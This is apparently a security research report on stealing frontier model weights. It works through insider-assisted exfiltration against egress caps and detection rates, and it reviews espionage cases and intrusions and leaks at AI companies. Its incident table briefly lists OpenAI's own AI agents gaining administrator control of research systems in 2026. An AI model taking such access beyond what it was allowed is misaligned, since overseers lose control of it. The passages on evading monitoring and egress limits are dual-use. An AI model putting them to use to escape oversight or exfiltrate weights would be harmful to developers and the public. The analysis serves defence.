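Outside the model, the two measures are not interchangeable, because a tighter cap delays even a theft that nobody notices, which better detection cannot do. But the cap also delays everyone else's data, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that strict limits can harm legitimate users.

A cap cannot be lower than what customers must receive, so both caps in the example would be strict for a site that serves the public. The looser one allows 108 gigabytes a day, while *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post that accompanies the paper by Rinberg and colleagues, roughly estimates that OpenAI produces one terabyte of text a day. A commenter on the post put both the daily output of one data centre and the size of a model at one to ten terabytes. With a cap of one terabyte a day, the insider could send out the example's two-terabyte model in two days, which would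 shorten the campaign by 76%. The caps in the table are more plausible for a research cluster whose results are small. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar assumption for their enclaves, and say that a developer needs other controls if its model is not much larger than the outputs it must send out.

### Where the assumptions fail

The constant chance of discovery is the least realistic assumption. If the defender instead has a 0.2% chance a day of discovering the theft during preparation and a 2% chance a day during the transfer, an insider raises the thieves' chance of success from 47% to 63% under the looser cap, a smaller gain than before. Under the tighter cap, the thieves have less than a 3% chance with or without an insider. An insider mostly saves thieves days of preparation, which matters less when the defender is good at spotting transfers. This holds only if the insider cannot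 also switch off the monitoring or explain away its alarms.

A 0.5% daily chance of detection is probably too high for the most capable attackers. At that rate, only about 3% of intrusions would last two years, but RAND writes that most advanced intrusions persist for years before anyone discovers them. At 0.1% a day, an outside team has an 81% chance of finishing undetected under the looser cap, and an insider raises that to 94%. Such a team needs an insider much less to stay hidden, but it would still finish 150 days earlier with one.

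A developer rarely knows its own rate of discovery, and this uncertainty favours long campaigns. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9% a day, the average is still 0.5%, but the chance that a 380-day campaign goes unnoticed is 36%, not 15%. That chance is about 68% at the lower rate and 3% at the higher one, which average to 36%. The percentages in the table are therefore too low for long campaigns against a developer that may be much worse at detection than it believes.

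Discovery also has to come early enough for someone to act. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before people can intervene, leaks over days or weeks that a response team might stop, and leaks so slow that the model may have lost its value by the time they finish. A daily chance of discovery fits the second kind best. With the first kind, even a correct alarm may come too late to help, as in the theft that AI 2027 describes.

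An insider saves little time by speeding up a step that the outside team could do alongside another. If the outside team looks for the weights while it is still working its way towards them, its first two steps take 90 days together instead of 150, and its preparation takes 135. The insider's preparation falls only from 45 to 40 days, so the insider saves 95 days rather than 150.

The transfer times depend on the size of the file and on how much of the connection the thieves can use. Compressing the file to a tenth of its size offsets a cap ten times tighter. Brown and colleagues estimate that compression could cut a theft from months to days, although they tested it directly only on models far smaller than frontier models. But thieves who fill the whole connection block normal traffic, and somebody will complain. Redwood Research considers it hard for an attacker to use a large share of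 the outgoing traffic. If the thieves can use only a tenth of the looser cap, the transfer takes 185 days again.

None of this arithmetic applies if someone carries the weights out of the building. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, another blog post, identifies only two ways the weights can leave, physically or through the internet connection. An egress limit covers only the second. In the example, an insider who can take out a readable copy on a storage device needs almost no transfer time. The campaign then lasts about 45 days and has an 80% chance of staying unnoticed, whichever cap the developer has installed. Searches at the exit would have to catch about 60% of such attempts to reduce that chance to 32%, the figure for a network transfer under the tighter cap.

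An insider's physical presence may therefore be worth more to thieves than anything the insider knows, especially when the developer controls its network well. Greenblatt accepted from the start that network controls leave this route open. He gave upload limits about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to get past the data centre's physical security, and suggested that developers search everyone who leaves and have maintenance staff work in groups that watch each other. The design by Thiergart and colleagues has this problem even in normal operation, because it sends large transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Protecting those copies depends on controlling who holds the media and the keys.

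### Running the stolen model

A thief with a complete, readable copy still needs chips, software and engineers. The weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run the model. If each chip had 100 gigabytes of memory, two terabytes of weights would fill 20 of them, leaving no memory for the computation itself. The chips also need fast connections to one another, because each holds only part of the model.

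How much more computing power the thief needs depends on the purpose. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a billion tokens would cost under $5,000, so a small group that could rent suitable machines could afford to ask a stolen model many questions. A state that wanted the model to do AI research would have to run many copies at once for months, which would take something closer to a data centre.

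To run the stolen weights, the thief also needs software that puts them together in the right architecture and divides the work among the chips. An insider who knows the architecture can save the thief's engineers some guessing, and one who has run the model at work can save them more. But to get that help, the thief has to stay in touch with the insider after the theft, when the developer may have started to investigate. A well-prepared thief would have the chips and engineers ready before the copy arrived. The developer can see almost none of this work because it happens on somebody else's premises.

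Delay in the earlier steps also makes the stolen model less valuable. If copying takes 185 days, the model is at least six months old when the thief first runs it, and the developer may have released a better one.

Intruders who lack the chips to run the model might not need to take the weights. Greenblatt points out that attackers who control a data centre could run the model there, without the developer's monitoring. He thinks this would be much less bad than losing the weights but could still cause huge problems. He also thinks developers could make it hard for attackers to continue without being caught. The intruders would not have to transfer the weights or supply their own computers, but they would lose access to the model as soon as the developer shut them out.

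## Espionage and crime cases that joined an insider to an outside intrusion

The number of days an insider saves in the worked example is invented, but five cases from outside AI have real dates. The targets were an aircraft engine, a uranium enrichment plant, a battery factory, a payments network and a cryptocurrency exchange. The battery factory case is the only one in which a court has convicted someone specifically for a plot to use an insider. Accounts of the other four come from charges that no jury has decided, a suspect's reported statements to police, a company's own account and unnamed intelligence sources.

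### The engine maker's office in Suzhou

In October 2018 a US grand jury charged ten people over intrusions into aerospace and technology companies between 2010 and 2015. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (US Department of Justice, 2018), officers of the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security directed a team of hackers and two employees at one of the companies. The officers wanted information about a turbofan engine for airliners that a French manufacturer was developing with an American partner. A Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable engine at the time. The indictment doesn't name the French manufacturer, which was identified at a later trial as Safran.

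Both employees worked at the firm's office in Suzhou, China. Tian Xi was a product manager, and Gu Gen managed the office's IT infrastructure and security. Prosecutors allege that an intelligence officer met Tian in mid-November 2013, arranged to bring him malware on 27 November, and asked him three times in December whether he had installed it. They say Tian reported on 25 January 2014 that he had.

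The hackers were also trying to break into the company from outside. On 17 January Gu told the officer that the firm was warning people about a fake email, and Chai Meng, a section chief in the Jiangsu branch, confirmed that his group had sent one. It isn't known whether the email fooled anyone, but the warning suggests that breaking in from outside had become harder by the time Tian acted eight days later.

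Gu was most useful to the hackers after the break-in. On 19 February one of the firm's computers contacted a domain that the hackers controlled, and US authorities soon alerted French officials. A week later the firm asked Gu, allegedly the hackers' informant, to look into that domain. According to the US Department of Justice's press release on the charges, *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders*, Gu warned the conspirators, who had the domain deleted that same day to limit their exposure.

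Tian provided physical access to a computer, and Gu passed on information about the investigation. The outsiders supplied the malware, the servers and domains that controlled it, and officers who coordinated everyone's work. The ultimate goal was to infiltrate the firm's network in France, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. WCPO's *Prosecutors tie alleged spymaster Yangun Xu to malware attack* reported a Safran project manager's testimony that his laptop picked up malware on a visit to China that January and that the IT department had to replace its hard drive. From a visitor's laptop, the hackers still had to get into the French network, find the engine data and send it out. The indictment lists no files taken from the firm, so the insiders seem to have got the group only partway through the second of the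 five staging steps.

These are allegations, and they may never come to trial. In November 2021 The Express Tribune reported that police had arrested none of the ten defendants. A court did hear evidence about Suzhou in the trial of Xu Yanjun, another Ministry officer, whom Belgian police had arrested in 2018. Prosecutors argued that Xu had directed the planting of the malware. The jury convicted him of conspiring to steal aviation secrets and of attempting to steal fan-blade technology from GE Aviation, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

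On appeal, Xu objected that some jurors might have relied on the Safran hacking and others on his dealings with a GE engineer. The Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Xu* (2024), holding that jurors had to agree that a conspiracy existed and that Xu had joined it, but not on which acts he took to further it. The verdict therefore does not establish what happened in Suzhou. President Biden granted Xu clemency in November 2024, before he had completed his sentence, as part of a prisoner swap, according to *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies* (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024).

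### The same group without an insider

Prosecutors allege inside help only at the French firm. They also accuse the group of breaking into other companies, including suppliers of parts for the same engine, entirely from outside. The dates in the indictment and the press release allow a rough comparison between the intrusion with inside help and those without it.

| Company | Inside help alleged | Dated events | Time |
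|---|---|---|---|
| French engine maker | Yes | First listed meeting with Tian in mid-November 2013; malware installed 25 January 2014; firm investigating by 26 February | Ten weeks to a foothold, then under five weeks to an investigation |
| Arizona aerospace company | No | Malware installed 30 May 2012; server entered 8 June; access until 9 May 2013 | Nine days from foothold to server, then eleven months of access |
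| Oregon parts supplier | No | Malware installed 26 September 2014; data theft until 7 May 2015 | Seven months before the company removed the malware |
| San Diego technology company | No | Malware installed by 7 August 2012; about 40 systems entered between 3 December 2013 and 15 January 2014 | Seventeen months of activity |
| Capstone Turbine, Los Angeles | No | Hackers in the network by 8 January 2010; malware still active in December 2012 | Almost three years of activity |

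The timelines of the two operations don't show that using an insider was slower, because they start at different points. The hackers' colleagues waited ten weeks for Tian to give them a foothold in the French firm, counting from when an officer met a potential helper. The hackers took nine days to reach a server of interest at the Arizona company, but that count starts when their malware was already in place. The indictment doesn't include how many weeks or months of failed attempts came before that.

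Differences between the targets also distort the comparison. The French firm was developing the engine, while the Arizona and Oregon companies made parts for it. If the group turned to insiders only where outside attacks had failed, its insider operations would look slow even if they were the fastest way into those companies. Prosecutors also list enough acts to support a charge, and may leave out most of what the hackers did.

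The hackers got into the Arizona company quickly but may have spent months inside before stealing data. The earliest date prosecutors give for the packaging of stolen data there is 19 February 2013, almost nine months after the malware arrived, though the hackers may have taken other data before then.

The comparison is more useful for understanding how such operations are discovered. Every intrusion in the main conspiracy used malware linked to a handful of shared accounts. The domain that exposed the Suzhou operation belonged to an account that a hacker had opened years earlier. By working with the hackers, Tian took on the risk of being exposed through their earlier intrusions, because investigators who traced one of the group's operations had a lead to the others.

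Gu's warning may have partly made up for this, though nobody can tell how much sooner the intrusions would have ended without it. The group kept hacking for at least 14 months after the domain disappeared. Its attack on the Oregon supplier ran through one of the French firm's web domains, though prosecutors do not link that to either employee.

### The engineer at Natanz

Stuxnet was malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and reporters have widely attributed it to the United States and Israel. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so somebody had to bring the malware in. One source called a Dutch mole "the most important way" of doing this, according to The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program*.

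*How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) describes the insider as an Iranian engineer recruited by the Dutch intelligence service AIVD, which American and Israeli intelligence had asked for help in 2004. According to the article, he entered the Natanz plant posing as a mechanic for a front company and first supplied data that helped the developers tailor the malware to the site (SC Media, *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*). Later he either installed the malware himself or infected a plant engineer's system. The account rests on four unnamed intelligence sources.

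In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant identified the insider as a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, rather than the Iranian. He installed equipment that contained the malware, according to NL Times. Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) reported that the newspaper investigated for two years and spoke to dozens of people, 19 of them from the two Dutch intelligence services. Van Sabben could not respond because he had died in a motorbike crash two years after the sabotage. It is unclear whether he knew what he was installing, and if he did not, the sabotage was not a combined campaign.

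Huib Modderkolk worked on both versions, so the later one is more a correction than independent confirmation. In both, a person with an apparently legitimate reason to be in the plant carried the malware in, but the two versions differ on who he was. No court has examined either version. A Dutch minister told parliament that the government had taken note of the report, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2024), an official record of questions and answers. A dispute followed over how much the Dutch services and ministers had known. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* argues that the services are unlikely to have acted independently.

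On either account, the insider got the outsiders' malware across the gap between the plant and the outside world, which remote hacking could not do directly. Once inside, the malware had to find the right machines and disrupt them, but nothing had to come out again. For a thief who wants model weights from an isolated network, getting in is the smaller part of the job, because terabytes of data then have to be moved out.

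About three years passed between the request to the Dutch and the start of the sabotage in 2007. That period included recruitment, research and malware development, so it is a poor guide to how long the delivery alone would have taken. Stuxnet became public in 2010, but the alleged Dutch role did not until 2019.

### The offer to a Tesla employee

In August 2020 a Russian, Egor Kriuchkov, made several trips to Nevada to persuade an employee at Tesla's battery plant to put malware on the company's network. His associates would then extract data and demand a ransom, according to the original charge in the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. The department referred only to a Nevada company. Associated Press' *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021) identified it as Tesla and reported that the employee was offered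 $1 million, while SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* gave the figure as $500,000.

The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI, and the plot ended after about three weeks of meetings, before any intrusion or theft. The outsiders had money and, by their own account, malware, but they had no insider, and their attempt to recruit one exposed them.

Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in March 2021 to conspiring to introduce malware. The court sentenced him to roughly the time he had already served, followed by deportation. His plea makes this the best-established of the five cases, but only as an attempt. Nobody found out whether the malware would have worked or how long the rest of the plan would have taken.

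This case shows that a reported approach can be a total loss for the group, which got nothing and had one of its members jailed. But it is only one case, so we can't tell from it whether real employees report often enough to pass the 53% break-even point in the worked example.

### The login sold at C&M Software

C&M Software links small Brazilian lenders to the country's central bank and its instant payment system, PIX. On 30 June 2025 thieves used that link to drain more than $100 million from the reserves of several institutions. Police arrested João Roque, a 48-year-old member of the company's IT team. According to The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*, local media and the Associated Press reported that he told police he had sold his login details, reportedly for about $2,700, to hackers who had approached him earlier in the year.

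Central Banking's *Brazil's 'biggest-ever' heist highlights cyber security gaps* dates the alleged sale to March, three to four months before the theft. The attackers may have spent part of that time learning the system. LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, wrote that they mapped the company's infrastructure once they were inside. With a valid login they didn't have to break in, but they still had to work out how to move the money. They may also have waited for a good moment.

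The theft itself took one night. The attackers moved money out of at least six institutions, according to Bitdefender, and investigators quickly froze about half of it. Brazil's federal police opened an inquiry on 2 July, two days after the theft. Stolen money is easier to notice than copied files, because accounts no longer balance after money is taken, while a company still has all its files after someone copies them.

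The public accounts disagree on important points. LACNIC wrote of billions of reais, which would be several times the sum in the press. C&M denied any flaw in its systems and blamed social engineering (manipulating a person), which could mean that the hackers tricked Roque out of his login or talked him into selling it. His reported statement to police is evidence that he sold it, but it is not a court finding. Security experts told Central Banking that basic measures at the banks could have prevented the theft, so the login probably wasn't enough by itself.

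### The support staff at Coinbase

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, received a $20 million ransom demand on 11 May 2025 from someone who claimed to have its customers' data. Coinbase reported in *Protecting our customers* (2025) that criminals had paid a small group of overseas support agents to copy data from its customer support tools. The data covered fewer than 1% of the exchange's monthly users. The criminals planned to use it to trick customers into handing over their money, and some did.

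The Coinbase case only partly fits the definition of a combined campaign. The insiders had permission to use the tools and copied the data themselves, and Coinbase describes no outside hacking of its network. The outsiders paid the bribes, ran the scams and demanded the ransom. An equivalent theft of weights would need an insider who could copy the whole file and deliver it to the outsiders without help.

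Coinbase had caught some of the agents before the extortion demand arrived, but the data was already gone. Citing the company's filing with the US financial regulator, Paganini (2025) reported in *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* that Coinbase had detected improper access in earlier months and dismissed the people involved. The newsletter author Molly White recalls that security researchers had also warned for months of scammers who seemed to have private Coinbase data. One researcher complained in February about mounting losses to scams.

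Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same $20 million as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. The incident was the biggest in the company's history and could cost it up to $400 million, according to Weiss and Roberts (2025). Most public information about how the theft worked comes from Coinbase, which had an interest in blaming a few rogue agents rather than its own systems. Its account gives no date for the first bribe, so readers cannot calculate how long the campaign took.

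### Saved time or opened doors

These cases can't be used to measure how much time an insider saves, because that would require comparing attacks on the same target with and without inside help. The Suzhou operation comes closest. The hackers tried a fake email and an insider at the same firm within weeks of each other, but nobody knows how long they would have needed to succeed by email alone.

These cases at least show that inside help does not always make a campaign fast. Attackers took ten weeks to get a foothold in Suzhou, three to four months to get from a purchased login to a theft in Brazil, and about three years to reach the first sabotage at Natanz. All three periods are longer than the 45 days of preparation with an insider in the worked example. If preparation in that example took ten weeks, the chance of staying unnoticed under the looser cap would be 64% instead of 73%, still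 far above the outside team's 34%.

There is better evidence that insiders give outsiders access. The person who carried the malware into Natanz reached machines with no internet connection, Tian reached a visitor's laptop, and Coinbase's agents could already see the customer records. In each case the insider had access that the outsiders lacked at the time. But this doesn't prove that the outsiders could not have got in on their own. The aerospace hackers allegedly got into at least four other companies without inside help, and may well have got into the French firm eventually.

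The two effects can be put on the same scale. An insider saves outsiders a month if they would otherwise have needed another month to find a way in. If they would never have found one, their campaign without the insider would continue indefinitely with no chance of success. The worked example assumes that outsiders can always get in given enough time. For a network as isolated as Natanz, that assumption could greatly understate the insider's importance.

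### The cases that nobody hears about

All five cases are public because something went wrong for the attackers, because they announced themselves, or because someone talked. An employee reported Kriuchkov. US authorities noticed the Suzhou malware. The thieves in Brazil left money missing from the accounts, and those at Coinbase sent a ransom demand. The account of Natanz depends on intelligence sources who spoke years later. A state that stole model weights through an insider would have no reason to demand a ransom, and the developer would still have its own copy, so nothing would be missing. The kind of theft that matters most for frontier AI is therefore the least likely to appear on a list of public cases.

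Failed approaches are also missing from the public record, except when they surface by accident. Sun Li, a former Boeing IT employee, testified at Xu's trial that he had refused Xu's offer of paid travel in return for information. Xu wrote to him in 2015 and 2016 but remained free until April 2018. The refusal became public because prosecutors needed a witness in a wider case. Known cases overstate how often recruitment works if most refusals stay private, but understate it if most successful recruitments stay secret. Public cases can't show which error is larger.

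The known cases don't show a standard price for an insider's help either. Roque allegedly sold his login for about $2,700. The GE engineer whom Xu approached downloaded five proprietary training files without permission, took $3,500 for travel and a presentation in China, and later cooperated with the FBI. The Tesla employee turned down at least $500,000. These cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the size of a bribe is a poor guide to how an employee will respond.

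The targets in some of these cases were worth about as much as a frontier model. GE estimated that one engine cost $107 million to develop, which is between the reported training costs of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The targets are harder to compare by size, because the indictment gives no volumes for the stolen aerospace data. The most valuable engineering documents can be short, and parts of an engine's design can be useful on their own, so it made sense to raid separate parts suppliers. A fragment of a weights file is worth far less. At Natanz and in the Tesla plot, the insider's job was to bring something small into the network. None of the five cases shows thieves moving terabytes past a defender who was watching for it, so they provide almost no evidence about the fourth staging step.

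| Case | Insider supplied | Outsiders supplied | Known time | How it came to light | What is established | Limits for weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French engine maker, Suzhou | Physical access to a laptop; warning of the investigation | Malware, servers, coordination | Ten weeks to a foothold | US authorities noticed the malware | Untested charges; evidence at Xu's trial, but no specific finding | No files listed as stolen from the firm |
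| Natanz | Data about the plant; physical delivery | Malware | About three years from request to sabotage | Malware public in 2010; sources spoke to journalists by 2019 | Two conflicting press accounts | Nothing had to leave; insider may have been unwitting |
| Tesla | Nothing; reported the offer | Money; malware, by their own account | About three weeks of meetings | Employee's report | Guilty plea to conspiracy | Failed before any intrusion |
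| C&M Software | Login details | Knowledge of how to move the money; the transfers | Three to four months from sale to theft | Missing money | Arrest and reported confession | One night was enough; about half the money frozen |
| Coinbase | Copies of customer records | Bribes, scams, extortion | Unknown; at least several months | Ransom demand | Mostly the company's own account | No outside intrusion described; customer records probably much smaller than weights |

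## Thefts, leaks and break-in tests at AI companies

People have published AI companies' model weights without permission at least three times: NovelAI's in 2022, Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. No public evidence ties any of these leaks to an insider working with outside hackers. In the other known incidents, people obtained documents, conversations, code or the use of a model, but not the weights, as far as is publicly known.

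| Company and date | Who had access | What they reached | Weights taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | An employee | Documents on AI chips and supercomputers | No |
| xAI, 2025 | An employee, according to xAI | Confidential files | None reported |
| OpenAI, 2026 | An employee, according to prosecutors | Recordings of meetings | OpenAI has seen no sign of it |
| NovelAI, 2022 | An outside intruder | Code repositories | Yes |
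| OpenAI, 2023 | An outside intruder | Staff discussions | No |
| Meta, 2023 | Approved researchers | Copies that Meta supplied | Yes |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee | A copy that Mistral supplied | Yes |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Vendors' contractors | Use of a model through an access key | No |
| OpenAI, June–July 2026 | OpenAI's own AI agents | Administrator control of some research systems | None reported |
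| OpenAI, July 2026 | Outside testers | Employee accounts and a code repository | No |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Outside testers | Sales, personnel and IT systems | No, according to Anthropic |

### Employees accused of acting without outside hackers

Linwei Ding is the only employee in the table who has faced a jury, and none of the charges against him concerned model weights. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reported that he removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's systems between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was a software engineer there, and downloaded more in December 2023, shortly before he resigned. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the documents dealt with AI chip technology and that he wanted them for a startup in China.

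Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets in March 2024 and added more counts before his trial. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*. That August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasoning that nothing at the trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government or showed that Ding meant to give officials the secrets.

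Ding's theft convictions stand. In September, Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today (2026) reports a fine of $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. Mint, The Indian Express and other outlets still wrote that autumn that Ding stole for China, but that part of the January verdict no longer holds.

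Prosecutors said Ding was secretly working with two companies based in China (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). In 2023 he founded a company that proposed to train large AI models. Ding's theft was the work of an insider alone, since nobody hacked Google to help him.

The eleven months of copying are also a poor guide to how long someone could copy weights unnoticed. Even at a megabyte a page, 2,000 pages come to two gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of a two-terabyte model. To copy such a model over eleven months, an employee would have to send out about six gigabytes every day.

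xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed a civil suit against Xuechen Li in 2025, alleging that he had taken confidential files before moving to OpenAI. Mint mentions the suit as one of several disputes over staff who change employers, and does not mention model weights. xAI could win with less proof than a criminal conviction requires. Prosecutors have also charged three other Silicon Valley engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. According to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, they sent confidential data to unauthorised locations, including Iran.

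### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 9 October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he hid a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in a conference room where OpenAI's leaders met and briefed government officials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026), OpenAI's security team found the device on 30 September and put a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, so if the allegation is true, he relied on being in the building rather than on any permission that came with his job.

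OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. In The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026), his lawyer at the time, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and stressed that prosecutors had charged his client under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent. The indictment of 27 October included only that charge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. The maximum sentence is five years.

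In mid-November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. But in a filing on 23 November, they said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations on Alfozan's personal computer, many touching on "what may be trade secrets". They also said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*). His defence denies that he was stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia and says he has "no special or covert ties" to its government.

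The next day a prosecutor told the court that Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. Engineers handle confidential files as part of their work, so having the material does not by itself show that he stole it. The judge at that hearing, Alex Tse, released him on a $1 million bond and said there was no "spy story" in the case at present, as Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reported. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January.

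Prosecutors say the recordings come from throughout September, but that Alfozan installed the recorder only around 28 September, two days before OpenAI found it. OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. If the dates are right, whoever made most of the recordings must have used another device, or used this one somewhere else first. OpenAI found the recorder quickly, but by then the recording had apparently been going on for weeks.

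Nobody has alleged an outside intrusion in this case. Recorded meetings would not help thieves copy files. They might help with the first staging step, finding where the weights are, though executives who discuss partnerships and capabilities probably say little about storage.

### Intruders, and partners who already had a copy

NovelAI sells AI tools for writing stories and making images. In October 2022 it announced that an intruder had got into its code repositories, and its image models and source code appeared on file-sharing networks. This is the clearest public case of an outside intrusion that ended with stolen weights. The intruder apparently needed no insider, and the models were only a few gigabytes each. A four-gigabyte file would pass through the looser cap in the worked example, 10 megabits per second, in under an hour. Hobbyists could run such models on a home computer, so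 the fifth staging step took almost no resources.

The weights of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, leaked without an intrusion. In February 2023 Meta began sending them to researchers who applied, and about a week later somebody put them on a public file-sharing network. The leak was more serious than NovelAI's, because Meta had reported that the largest LLaMA model was competitive with the best models other laboratories had described. That model had 65 billion weights, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which would take about 29 hours to pass through the same cap. But a cap on Meta's network could not have prevented the leak, because Meta had sent the files out itself.

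In January 2024, an unfamiliar model turned up online, and users noticed how closely it resembled one from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model. Mistral had marked the copy so that it could recognise it. Such a mark might deter a customer's staff from leaking a model, and it can help the developer work out which copy leaked, but only after the weights are public.

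RAND lists five places where weights must be readable, including the premises of organisations that run a model for themselves. Meta's and Mistral's weights both leaked from copies held by others, so a developer assessing its exposure has to count its partners' staff as well as its own.

In April 2026, contractors who worked for vendors used an access key to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. They could send requests to the model but did not get its weights, because Anthropic's partners did not hold them.

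### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not enter the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The Indian Express later reported that the details concerned GPT-4 and that OpenAI says the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company.

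Material open to everyone inside a company may still have value to an outsider. The intrusion fits the view of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that research ideas leak more easily than weights, since the hacker only had to reach a place where people talked. A thief with help from any employee would not have needed to break in.

OpenAI told its staff and board about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. According to Digital Trends, this was because no customer or partner data had been stolen and the company believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. A newspaper revealed the hack in July 2024, about 15 months later. If OpenAI was right about the hacker, the harm was probably small, but the delay illustrates why RAND considers counts of known attacks misleading.

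### Hacktron's entry to OpenAI

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security startup, broke into OpenAI and reported it under the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find security flaws. They began at OpenAI's public discussion forum, took over the ChatGPT accounts of several employees, and used one of those accounts to reach the company's internal code.

Hacktron said it went from the first sign of a flaw to internal access in less than 72 hours, according to India TV's *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* adds that the work took an AI agent a few days and the humans only a few hours. Infobae says the researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI, but NDTV Profit says that sum covered a two-month project that also found flaws affecting Slack, Zoom and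 Meta. The AI bill for OpenAI alone must therefore have been smaller, though neither figure includes the researchers' time.

These events almost certainly took place on 25 July, the date given in Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, because the researchers succeeded with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) places them in June.

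The value of the code is disputed. Deutscher repeats a claim by the Wall Street Journal's sources that the repository contains OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI says the repository holds no model weights and that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict access controls. Both may be true, since a repository can contain valuable research ideas without containing weights. Hacktron says it proposed a harmless change to the code to prove it had access, then stopped, and that it did not study or download the code.

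OpenAI fixed the flaws in its own systems within about 14 hours of the report, thanked the researchers and paid them $6,500. The payment looks small relative to the possible harm, but it covered only those flaws. The forum's software belonged to another company, so the flaw in it fell outside the programme.

This was an account takeover, since the employees did not know about it, but it allows a rough estimate of how much time an insider would have saved Hacktron. Any employee who could already read the repository would have saved the researchers under three days. In the worked example, the outside team spends 60 days finding the weights and 90 reaching them. The comparison is uneven because the weights are not in the repository. But if reaching ordinary internal systems now takes days, an insider who can open only those systems saves thieves very little time, and the insiders who matter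 are those with deeper access.

### Cathedral's entry to Anthropic

In October 2026 another security startup, Cathedral Systems, got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. It used AI agents to get in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, of the kind thousands of firms use for sales and personnel. According to Infobae, whose account is based on a Washington Post report, Cathedral reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

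Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said nobody had accessed the code, the weights or customers' conversations with Claude. A spokesperson told Reuters that the data included business contact details and basic account records. This description omits the most sensitive items on Cathedral's list but does not rule them out.

The two companies also disagree about the test. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company closed off access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the bug bounty rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum.

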